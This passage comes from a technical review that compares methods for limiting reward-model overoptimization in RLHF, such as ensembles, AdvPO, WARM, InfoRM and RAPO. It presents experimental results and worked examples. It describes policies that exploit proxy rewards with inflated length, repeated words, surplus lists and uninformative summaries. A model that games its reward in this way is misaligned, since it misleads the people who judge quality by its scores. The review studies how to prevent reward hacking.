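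Much of AdvPO's advantage over the ensemble on summaries seems to come from its reference answers, which were the responses that annotators had preferred. The ensemble had none, and a version of AdvPO without them lost to the full version by 74% to 17%, almost as heavily as the ensemble did. A fairer comparison uses the same uncertainty measure to penalize each response, without reference answers. This method beat the ensemble by 64% to 26% on summaries and by 39.5% to 31% on dialogues. The result suggests that one large reward model can give better uncertainty estimates than three smaller ones, although its reward scores may also have been more accurate.

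### Larger models and less favorable results

Coste and colleagues called for replications with larger models and other datasets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model, and proxy reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy still overoptimized against ensembles of four proxies under either risk-averse rule. The study's basic reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. If the ensemble runs had none either, the result agrees with the earlier finding that ensembles need a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization.

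Response length may explain why the variance penalty failed. With the penalty, responses grew almost to the maximum length, as they did in ordinary training, while worst-case optimization produced shorter ones. If all four proxies overrated long answers, their scores would have agreed, and the penalty would have been small.

Dai and colleagues also measured where the proxies go wrong. They call a token (a word or part of a word) *unsupported* if it would almost never appear at that point in the reward model's training data. They compared responses generated during training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts, and checked how often a proxy and the gold model agreed on which was better. In three runs, the proxy and gold model agreed 72 to 76% of the time when the response from training had no unsupported tokens, but only 58 to 62% when it had some. Their own method teaches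 the policy to avoid unsupported tokens and leaves other rewards unchanged. It prevented overoptimization with all three sizes of proxy, and also when they flipped 15% of the labels.

In a further test, GPT-4o replaced the gold model as the judge. The policy trained on a single reward model beat the starting model in 51% of comparisons after 79 steps and 47% after 158. With worst-case optimization, the win rate fell from 53% to 52% over the same steps. Worst-case optimization prevented most of the decline but improved little on the starting model, while Dai and colleagues' method reached 62%.

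In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) provide the least favorable evidence. They trained policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters to write summaries and follow instructions. Their ensemble had three proxies, each smaller than the single proxy used in ordinary training, and used the mean of their scores minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The table shows how often a policy's response beat a reference answer according to the gold model.

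| Task and policy | Before training | Single proxy | Ensemble | AdvPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% |

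The ensemble did worse than a single proxy on all four summary tests. It did better on the instruction tests, but only by keeping the policy about as good as it was before training. AdvPO did better than the ensemble on four of the six tests. Some of these results, including four of the ensemble's six, come from a single training run.

The proxies' small size does not explain the worst result, because three proxies of 1 billion parameters gave almost the same win rate, 5.9%. One of the ensemble policy's summaries was mostly the word "help" repeated. All three proxies may have scored such text too highly. A penalty on disagreement could even encourage it, if the proxies' scores differ less on repetitive text than on ordinary summaries. Clean labels may also matter. Coste and colleagues found that proxies trained without label noise disagreed much less to begin with, which reduces the effect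 of a penalty.

Early stopping would have been a strong alternative to AdvPO. With the smallest policy, training on a single proxy reached a peak win rate of 55.8%, higher than AdvPO's final result, before falling to 21.0%. A developer without a gold model would need another way to find that peak, such as regular human evaluation.

Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, also uses a single proxy. In their form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. For each response, SignCert-PO calculates how much the weights in the proxy's last layer would have to change to move the response's score to the other side of the average. If a small change would be enough, the method reduces the response's influence on training or even reverses it. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate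 in five of the six tests, including 60.0% with the smallest policy, but the gold reward still collapsed when the KL coefficient was only 0.001.

The measured training times were closer than one would expect from the case for AdvPO. Three small proxies took about as long per training step as one larger proxy, and Ono and colleagues' own implementation of AdvPO took about 50% longer than the ensemble. AdvPO also requires the reward model's training data to calculate $M$, which developers may not have if they use somebody else's model. However, an ensemble of full-sized models still needs much more memory than AdvPO.

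### What the simulated preferences leave out

The gold model is a neural network that imitates human judgements, so a bad response counts as a success if both it and the proxies score it highly. In one of Coste and colleagues' examples, a question about the airport closest to Seattle, training on a single proxy produced a long answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The risk-averse rules prevented overoptimization as measured by the gold model, but their answers were only more readable, not reliably accurate, and placed the same airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away.

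A different judge can show whether a result depends on one gold model. When Ono and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model judge the smallest policy's summaries, every method scored lower, but their order stayed the same, with the ensemble last at 3.5%. It is harder to correct for using the gold model to choose settings. Ono and colleagues tuned every method with it, and Coste and colleagues used it to choose the KL penalties in their main comparison. Developers who only have human ratings could not tune as precisely, although most reasonable variance penalties worked well in Coste and colleagues' tests.

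Random label flips are also a poor substitute for conflicting values. If response $a$ would beat $b$ with probability $p$, flipping a quarter of the labels changes this to

$$0.75\,p+0.25\,(1-p)=0.25+0.5\,p.$$

The new probability rises with $p$, so the order of the Borda counts stays the same. With unlimited data and a flexible reward model, the flips would not affect the ranking. With limited data, the flips halve the differences between Borda counts, so a proxy needs roughly four times as many comparisons to detect those differences equally well. The flips therefore mainly increase epistemic uncertainty, the kind that ensembles measure.

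Suppose instead that a quarter of annotators always prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones. With enough comparisons, all five proxies would learn the same compromise and give similar scores. The ensemble's variance would be small even though the annotators disagreed, so a variance penalty would not help the minority. These experiments have only one gold score per response, so they could not show whether anyone was worse off.

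The models are also small by the standards of 2026. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the proxies were almost as large as the policy (1.3 billion parameters against 1.4 billion), and that they added to the gains from larger proxies or more data. But the largest policies in these simulations have 7 billion parameters, while Nvidia's report that larger policies increasingly exploit reward models is about a policy with 550 billion.

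## Experiments with human preference data: errors that ensemble members share

Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on labels from a gold model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used data labeled by people. They also varied the pretrained language model that ensemble members start from, which most ensembles hold fixed.

### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tuning runs

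Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 text model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Only the random seed differed between runs, which changed the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A *fine-tune ensemble* contains five reward models from one pretraining run, while a *pretrain ensemble* contains one from each of the five runs.

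The experiments covered three tasks. The reward models for Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and helpful replies (from HH-RLHF) were trained on human comparisons. Those for news summaries, which must agree with their source article, were trained on examples labeled for whether one text follows from another. Disagreement within these ensembles represents epistemic uncertainty. None of the tests measured whether people disagreed about a response.

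Two automatic judges evaluated the results. One was a larger T5 model trained on the same data as the reward models. The other was Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data and was prompted to pick the better response. It compared each pair eight times in each order, and the majority verdict was used.

Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models picked the better summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two from the same run.

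Reward models from the same pretraining run also shared some errors. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 2.63 on average, and models from different runs scored them 2.35. Rescoring with a model from the same run therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as rescoring with a model from a different run.

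### Putting the scores on one scale

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding a constant to all of one member's scores leaves its preferences unchanged. But it can change which response ranks first by the ensemble's minimum, median, or mean minus standard deviation. Suppose three models give response A scores of 1, 1 and 0, and response B scores of 0, 0 and 1.5. The median is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A ranks first. If we add 5 to both of the first model's scores, A has 6, 1 and 0, and B has 5, 0 and 1.5. A's median is still 1, but B's rises to 1.5, so B ranks first. Both means rise by the same amount, so A still has the higher mean.

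Like Yang and colleagues in *RewardUQ*, Eisenstein and colleagues keep every member's scores centered near zero on each prompt. They do this by adding a term to the loss for each comparison:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2,\qquad \eta=0.01.$$

Scores of 5.5 and 4.5 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, but the added term is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The factuality models did not need this correction because their labels apply to single texts and so fix the scale.

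### The gain comes mostly from averaging

The table shows how often the best-of-n pick beat a response from the starting policy, according to the larger T5 judge. Best-of-n chose from 64 candidates for each summary and 32 for each reply.

| Reward | Summaries, 220 million | Summaries, 3 billion | Replies, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
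| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

With 3-billion-parameter reward models, averaging the ensemble members' rewards worked best on both tasks. On summaries, averaging gained 4.7 points over a single model, and taking the minimum instead reduced that gain by 1.7 points. On replies, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lost about half of the gain. Risk aversion helped only with the smallest models on summaries, by a point or less. Varying the pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule. With averaging on summaries, a fine-tune ensemble gained 2.0 points over a single model, and an ensemble whose members also differed in pretraining gained a further 2.7.

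Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and some runs overoptimized. The next table shows the larger T5 judge's average score for helpful replies after training against the smallest reward models. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy move further.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
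|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Pretrain ensembles delayed the decline and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With larger reward models, though, the T5 judge's scores for policies trained on pretrain ensembles did not fall at any coefficient tested. Subtracting the standard deviation had no consistent effect. In the last row of the table, it halved the pretrain ensemble's score but raised the fine-tune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24.

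This differs from Coste and colleagues' simulations, where in reinforcement learning risk aversion contributed at least as much as averaging. One possible reason is that Eisenstein and colleagues always subtracted one standard deviation, and a tuned penalty might have done better.

Ensembles also beat single models when PaLM 2 was the judge, but its ratings showed more overoptimization. Win rates fell for some policies that had moved far from their starting point, a decline that did not appear in the T5 judge's ratings. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. The 90% win rate may be too high for the same reason.

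### Failures that an ensemble does not detect

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the mean of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models, then looked for large changes in the policies' outputs. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, but training took both features far beyond anything in the data. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little information is unlikely to contradict its source.

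Policies trained on the individual ensemble members mostly changed in the same ways, which is why combining the members did not help. The evidence is weaker for lists, because only three of the five policies reached the 50% level. The other two reward models may still have given lists higher scores, since a policy does not always learn every feature that its reward model rewards.

An ensemble's disagreement is most informative when two responses are close in quality, because small differences between the members can change which response is preferred. It is unreliable for text unlike the training data, because all the members may extrapolate the same trend. Suppose longer summaries are slightly better within the range of lengths that annotators saw, but stop improving after 20 extra words. If five reward models learned to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points per extra word, they would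 add between 8 and 12 points for 100 extra words, and all five would overestimate the benefit of the added length.

Risk-averse scoring barely helps in this example. The minimum still rises by 0.08 points per word, without limit. The standard deviation grows by only 0.014 points per word, so subtracting it removes little of the trend. A variance penalty eventually stops the growth because it increases with the square of the length, but at $\lambda=0.5$ the score peaks only at 500 extra words. The members agree because they learned the same rule from the same data, so their agreement is not evidence that the rule still holds for longer summaries.

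### An earlier warning

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had already found that disagreement within an ensemble is a weak sign of error. All the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, but they differed in their final layer's starting values and in which comparisons they trained on.

One experiment tested whether disagreement among ensemble members could identify the comparisons most worth labeling. An algorithm took 16 unlabeled pairs of summaries at a time and requested a human label for the pair on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. Two other selection rules did no better.

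That result could mean that the pairs were all about equally informative, so they also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. If the model gave a pair a 50% probability, for example, they treated the pair as a real toss-up, so its uncertainty was aleatoric. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from these probabilities and compared the members' disagreement about each pair with the ensemble's error.

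The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42 members. For normally distributed quantities, a rank correlation of 0.36 means that of two randomly drawn pairs, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so good calibration does not show that the disagreement is informative.

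Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model made the members too similar, and suggested pretraining several models separately. Eisenstein and colleagues did this in their pretrain ensembles. Separate pretraining improved the ensembles, but not enough to prevent the failures with lists and length. Gleave and Irving also proposed using the uncertainty estimates for risk-averse reinforcement learning, but did not test this.

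### More members do not remove a shared bias

The theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* about averaging unbiased reward models also covers biased ones. Let $\bar r$ be the average of all the reward models that one training procedure could produce. As an ensemble gains independently trained members, the policy optimized for the ensemble's mean approaches the same gold reward as the policy optimized for $\bar r$. If $\bar r$ is the gold reward plus a bias $b$, the ensemble's policy therefore approaches the gold reward of the best policy for the biased reward.

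A bias too small to notice on a test set can greatly change a policy's style. In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, a bias of $b$ in favor of lists multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{b/\beta}$. Eisenstein and colleagues used a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.05$ in the run where lists became common. If the starting policy wrote lists 8% of the time, as in the data, a bias of 0.12 points would raise that to 50%. With the same bias and half the KL coefficient, lists would make up 92% of replies.

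The theorem also helps explain why separate pretraining is useful. If all members share one pretrained model, $\bar r$ includes whatever bias that model introduces. If the pretraining varies too, biases specific to one run average out, while biases that come from the comparisons or the model design remain. The theorem covers only the mean, but taking the minimum across members does not remove a fully shared bias either. The paper includes no experiments with ensembles.

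### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid the cost of running several reward models by averaging the models themselves. They fine-tune $M$ reward models and then average each weight across them:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

The result is a single reward model of the usual size. Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless network. It works here because all the models start from the same pretrained model and their weights stay close together during fine-tuning. In the tests, a blend of two such models was at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. To make the models differ, Ramé and colleagues vary the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, and the checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts.

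"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" argues that averaging the weights of several reward models reduces the effect of wrong labels. Each training run memorizes wrong labels differently, so averaging weakens what was memorized and keeps what the runs have in common. The paper found that an ordinary ensemble memorizes the wrong labels. The argument treats inconsistent labels as noise around a correct answer, so the method addresses reward-model error and does not represent disagreement between people.

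On summarization, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to what the WARM paper calls a preference oracle. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised the reward given by a separate control model. It also delayed that reward's collapse but did not prevent it.

WARM cannot combine separately pretrained models, because their weights are too different to average. It therefore needs models that start from the same pretrained weights, which Gleave and Irving, as well as Eisenstein and colleagues, identified as a source of shared errors. It also outputs only one score, which leaves no disagreement to penalize, so any benefit comes from averaging rather than risk aversion.

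### Penalizing distance from familiar responses

Because ensemble members can all make the same error, another approach is to measure directly how unusual a response is. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research in this direction, and Yu and colleagues penalize unfamiliar responses in best-of-n sampling. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea during reinforcement learning.

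The reward model InfoRM has an *information bottleneck*. It converts each response into a list of numbers, $s$, adds random noise, and calculates the reward from the noisy list. The loss includes a penalty for any difference between the distribution of $s$ and a standard normal distribution. Storing details about a response increases this penalty, so training should keep only the details that help to predict preferences. This can filter out irrelevant features, but if annotators tended to prefer longer answers, length helps to predict their choices and the bottleneck may keep it.

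During reinforcement learning, Miao and colleagues subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy's responses:

$$r(x,y)-\gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $s$ over the starting policy's responses. The square root is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a response lies from the average in units of the usual variation. If one number in $s$ normally varies by 1 and another by 0.1, changing the first by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, while changing the second by 0.5 gives a distance of 5. AdvPO uses a similar formula but measures unfamiliarity relative to the responses that annotators compared.

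To check that distance identifies bad responses, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag replies that were excessively cautious, off-topic or repetitive. Across 15 datasets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the flagged replies were consistently far from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's representation. Distance in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably indicate these problems.

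They trained policies on human comparisons from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 judge the responses. Each cell below gives the percentages of helpfulness prompts on which InfoRM with the distance penalty won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9–13.6 | 38.1–20.8 | 47.5–16.2 | 38.1–19.9 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 45.5–16.7 | 37.8–20.9 | 61.9–14.3 | 50.2–16.3 |
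| Ensemble, variance penalty | 50.3–15.9 | 39.3–20.1 | 56.1–15.6 | 49.0–16.9 |
| WARM | 61.8–10.6 | 48.8–15.5 | 64.5–13.0 | 60.6–12.7 |
| Single model with KL penalty | 66.3–9.6 | 71.2–6.9 | 76.1–8.8 | 64.8–11.3 |
| InfoRM without distance penalty | 28.2–24.2 | 25.8–20.8 | 31.5–19.4 | 31.5–28.1 |

The full method beat every alternative. On these prompts, adding the distance penalty to InfoRM made only a small difference, so most of the improvement came from the bottleneck. The penalty mattered more on prompts that test harmlessness. On Qwen 2.5, InfoRM without the distance penalty lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by 37.8% to 29.7%, but with the distance penalty it won by 33.9% to 27.1%.

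These comparisons provide no more support for risk-averse ensembles than Eisenstein and colleagues' results do. Of the three ensemble rules, the plain mean did best on Mistral and Qwen 2.5, worst-case optimization did best on Llama 2, and all three were nearly equal on Llama 3. WARM did worse than all three on every model, so saving computation this way may reduce quality.

The benefit of the distance penalty also depends on how much overoptimization there is to prevent. Miao and colleagues repeated the test with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, instead of equal numbers, which lowers the risk of overoptimization. InfoRM with the penalty then beat InfoRM alone by only 26.3% to 24.0% on helpfulness and 28.5% to 19.8% on harmlessness. GPT-4 was the judge throughout, so responses that exploit a bias GPT-4 shares with the reward models would count as improvements.

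A distance penalty would probably have caught some of the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, but not others. A summary twice the usual length is likely to be an outlier. But if the starting policy already writes lists in 8% of its replies, no single list is very unusual. Because the penalty applies to each response separately, a policy could increase that share to 50% without producing any response far from familiar ones. The KL penalty does discourage such a change in frequency, but it was too weak to prevent it in the run where lists became dominant.

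### Use in released models

Google DeepMind used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, a family of released open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning used an improved version of WARM, with reward models trained on human feedback, as well as rewards from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. The report's account of this training mentions no penalty for disagreement or for a wide reward distribution.

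In blind comparisons by human judges on Chatbot Arena, Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model scored 1338 points, well above its predecessor's 1220. The developers had also changed many other parts of the training, and the report does not test what weight averaging contributed. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. That description does not name a reward-model method, so it is unclear whether Gemma 4 still uses WARM.

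## Reinforcement learning with risk-averse objectives

Dorka trained two policies with the same distributional reward model to see whether a risk-averse score leads to different behavior. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. During reinforcement learning, each policy generated two responses to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring one more probable, in proportion to the gap between their scores. One policy's score was the mean of the predicted distribution, and the other's was the expected exponential utility, which Dorka calculated by applying $-e^{-aR}$ to each predicted quantile and averaging the results.

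The attribute ratings behind these scores run from 0 to 1, so the utility is close to risk-neutral unless $a$ is fairly large. Suppose one response is guaranteed to score 0.6, and another has an even chance of scoring 0.3 or 0.9. The uncertain response has the same expected utility as a guaranteed score of 0.56 at $a=1$, but only 0.43 at $a=5$.

By the end of training, the policy trained on the utility had higher predicted quantiles at every level from 5% to 25%, and the two policies' mean rewards were similar. Dorka concludes that the risk-averse policy writes fewer very poor responses. But Dorka evaluated both policies only with the reward model that supplied the training signal. The result shows that training raised its target score, but the policy could have done this by finding responses whose predicted distributions are too narrow. Testing whether people would see fewer bad answers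 would require having them rate responses from both policies and counting the low ratings.

The average 5% quantile can also rise without the policy producing fewer bad responses, even if the reward model is right. This happens when the policy's good responses become less divisive while its worst responses stay the same. Distance from the starting model also affects the comparison. At $a=1$, raising a score predicted with certainty from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the utility by only about 0.05, so the same KL coefficient restrains the utility-trained policy about twice as strongly as one trained on the score itself. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would separate this effect from risk aversion.

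The uncertainty in this experiment is meant to be aleatoric, but the experiment did not test whether anyone who disagreed with the majority was better off.

### A stronger KL penalty where the reward is uncertain

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* leaves the reward as it is and changes the KL penalty. Ordinary training subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each response's reward. The variance-aware method multiplies that term by the variance of the reward estimate, $\sigma^2(x,y)$:

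$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A response with an uncertain reward stays near its original probability, whether the estimated reward is high or low. Subtracting the variance from the reward, by contrast, penalizes every uncertain response.

The paper illustrates the method with a policy that chooses among three responses, each with the same probability at first. The response with the lowest true reward has the most uncertain estimate, so it often looks best by chance. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of estimates and optimized a policy for each. Without variance information, the chance of ending with a lower true reward than the starting policy was 39%. With it, the chance was 0.15%. (That would be one and a half draws out of 1,000, so the figure presumably comes from a fitted curve.)

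The example suits the method well because the optimizer is given the exact variances and the response it should avoid is the most uncertain one. If the most uncertain response had been the best, the method would have been slow to adopt it. The paper acknowledges that ordinary training may achieve higher reward when the estimates happen to be accurate.

The paper's formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{R/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, also has a problem. If two responses both have a reward of 2, with variances of 1 and 4, and $\beta=1$, the factors are 7.4 and 1.6, which favors the more certain response. Subtracting 4 from both rewards doesn't change which response people prefer, but the factors become 0.14 and 0.61, which favors the uncertain one. Partway through, the proof divides each response's reward by that response's variance, which changes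 the problem being solved. A correct solution first subtracts a baseline from the rewards.

### Eighty policies per method

The language-model experiments measured how much training outcomes vary when the reward is noisy. For each combination of policy and reward model, the researchers trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the variance-aware one. They chose the KL coefficients so that both sets of policies moved about equally far from the starting model.

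In the part of the experiment on epistemic uncertainty, GPT-2 was trained against an ensemble of ten reward models that shared one language model and differed in their final layers. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters scored its outputs.

The reward for Mistral 7B and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was more artificial. A language model was prompted to simulate a diverse population judging how pleasing a text is and to output a range of scores between 1 and 100, with a wider range if people would disagree. The reward in training was a random number from that range, and the "true" reward was the midpoint. No people rated the texts, so the experiment tests resistance to added noise more than resistance to human disagreement.

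The table shows how often a trained policy had a lower true reward than the starting model.

| Policy | Source of reward | Ordinary penalty | Variance-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen 0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
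| Qwen 0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The risk fell in all seven cases, and the paper reports every difference as statistically significant. Four of the differences are much too large to be due to chance, but the other three are only five to seven percentage points, which could easily be chance with 80 policies per method.

Average reward was the same under both methods. Risk was lower because repeated training runs gave more similar results. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, the standard deviation between Mistral policies fell from about 0.42 points to 0.14. Both figures are very small on a scale of 1 to 100, and responses were limited to 32 tokens. The experiments support the claim that the method makes training more consistent, but they provide little evidence about the quality of full-length answers.

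The benefit also depends on how much the uncertainty varies across responses. If every response had the same variance, the method would amount to ordinary training with a different $\beta$. When the researchers narrowed the scoring range from 1–100 to 1–10, the variances became more alike, and the ratio of the ordinary policies' variance to that of the variance-aware policies fell from 4.5 to 1.8.

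### Dividing the reward by its variance

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, the same three researchers, supply the missing baseline. Their method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), keeps the ordinary KL penalty and replaces the reward with

$$S(x,y)=\frac{R(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)},$$

where $c_x$ is the average reward for the prompt, with more weight on the more certain responses. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, with variances of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. The baseline is 1.59, and the new scores are 0.35, 0.82 and −1.18. Training then favors the second response over the first, whose higher reward is much less certain. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance would give 2.6, 1.95 and 0.95, which leaves the first response on top.

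Banerjee and colleagues prove that weighting by variance in this way minimizes the chance of ending with a policy worse than the starting one. The proof assumes known variances, a very small change to the policy, and normally distributed errors centered on the true reward. Because of the last assumption, the theorem does not cover a bias that every reward model shares.

In simulations with known variances and between 50 and 1,000 possible responses, the optimal method ended below the starting policy in 5 to 7% of cases, compared with 16 to 19% for ordinary optimization. However, the method needs reasonably accurate variances. In another simulation, ordinary optimization, which ignores uncertainty, had a risk of 3.4%. Using variances estimated from five reward models lowered the risk to 2.3%, but using estimates from three raised it to 5.2%.

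RAPO is an approximation because the optimal method can't be applied exactly to language models. A long response has such a tiny probability that the calculation would underflow, and the theorem's limit on the size of the change would allow practically no training. When Banerjee and colleagues solved the problem exactly for 512 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, ordinary optimization had a risk of 29 to 32%, depending on how unequal the candidates' starting probabilities were. RAPO had a risk of 24 to 27%, and the optimum was about 24%.

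They then trained full policies on instructions from AlpacaFarm. The proxy was an ensemble of 20 scoring layers on a shared model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 9,691 human comparisons. Each run used one scoring layer as its reward and the other 19 to estimate the variance. They evaluated the policies with AlpacaFarm's reward model, which they did not use in training. The table gives the share of policies that ended no better than the starting model.

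| Policy | KL limit | Ordinary reward | Reward minus 0.1 × variance | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 20.2% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 2 | 47.2% | 46.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The results for Qwen are the clearest evidence so far that information about variance can improve training. As the ordinary policies moved further from the starting model, more of them became worse than it, which is a sign of overoptimization. The risk of ending up worse than the starting model stayed low with RAPO.

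However, the baseline was weak. A single scoring layer picked the response that people preferred in only 58.6% of held-out comparisons. RAPO used all 20 layers, 19 of them through the variance, while ordinary training used one. The table omits the obvious comparison, which is training on the mean of all 20. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging provides most of the benefit of an ensemble.

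This also helps explain why the variance penalty made almost no difference here, although it helped in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. They subtracted the penalty from the ensemble's mean, whereas here it was subtracted from one layer's score. The best multiple of the variance also depends on the scale of the rewards, and these training runs used only one multiple, 0.1.

The table counts how many policies fell below the starting model but does not show how much the others improved, so a method that made tiny but dependable gains would look excellent. Because the KL limit is a maximum, a policy that stayed close to the starting model also counts under every larger limit, so policies in the same row may have moved different distances.

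Banerjee and colleagues also depart from RAPO's formula by using one baseline for a whole batch of prompts. They cannot use each prompt's average reward because training draws one response at a time for each prompt, so the average would equal that response's own reward. Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero across prompts, so a good response can fall below the batch's baseline just because its prompt's scores are low.

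With five models in the ensemble instead of 20, RAPO still had the lowest risk on Qwen, at 15 to 22% compared with 48 to 74% for ordinary training. The risk for ordinary training was also much higher than in the runs with 20 models. Since ordinary training does not use the variance, something besides the quality of the variance estimate must have changed between the two sets of runs.

### Distributional models used for their mean or median

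Several 2026 papers report that a distributional reward model led to a better policy. In most of them, the policy was not trained on a risk-averse score, so those results reflect the quality of the reward model rather than the benefit of risk aversion.

Wang and colleagues used the mean of their diffusion model's samples as the reward. They tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on prompts from UltraFeedback and compared the result with policies trained on two single-score reward models, ArmoRM and FsfairX. The diffusion model uses FsfairX's internal features. Both benchmarks in the table use a language model as the judge.

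| Reward model in training | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion, mean score | 2.0 | 74.8 |

Training on FsfairX raised the MT-Bench score by 14.2 points over the starting model, and training on the diffusion model raised it by 1.2 points more. All four Arena-Hard v2 scores are at the very bottom of the scale, so a difference of 0.7 points is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested a penalty for spread only when choosing among existing responses, so they have not shown how it would affect training.

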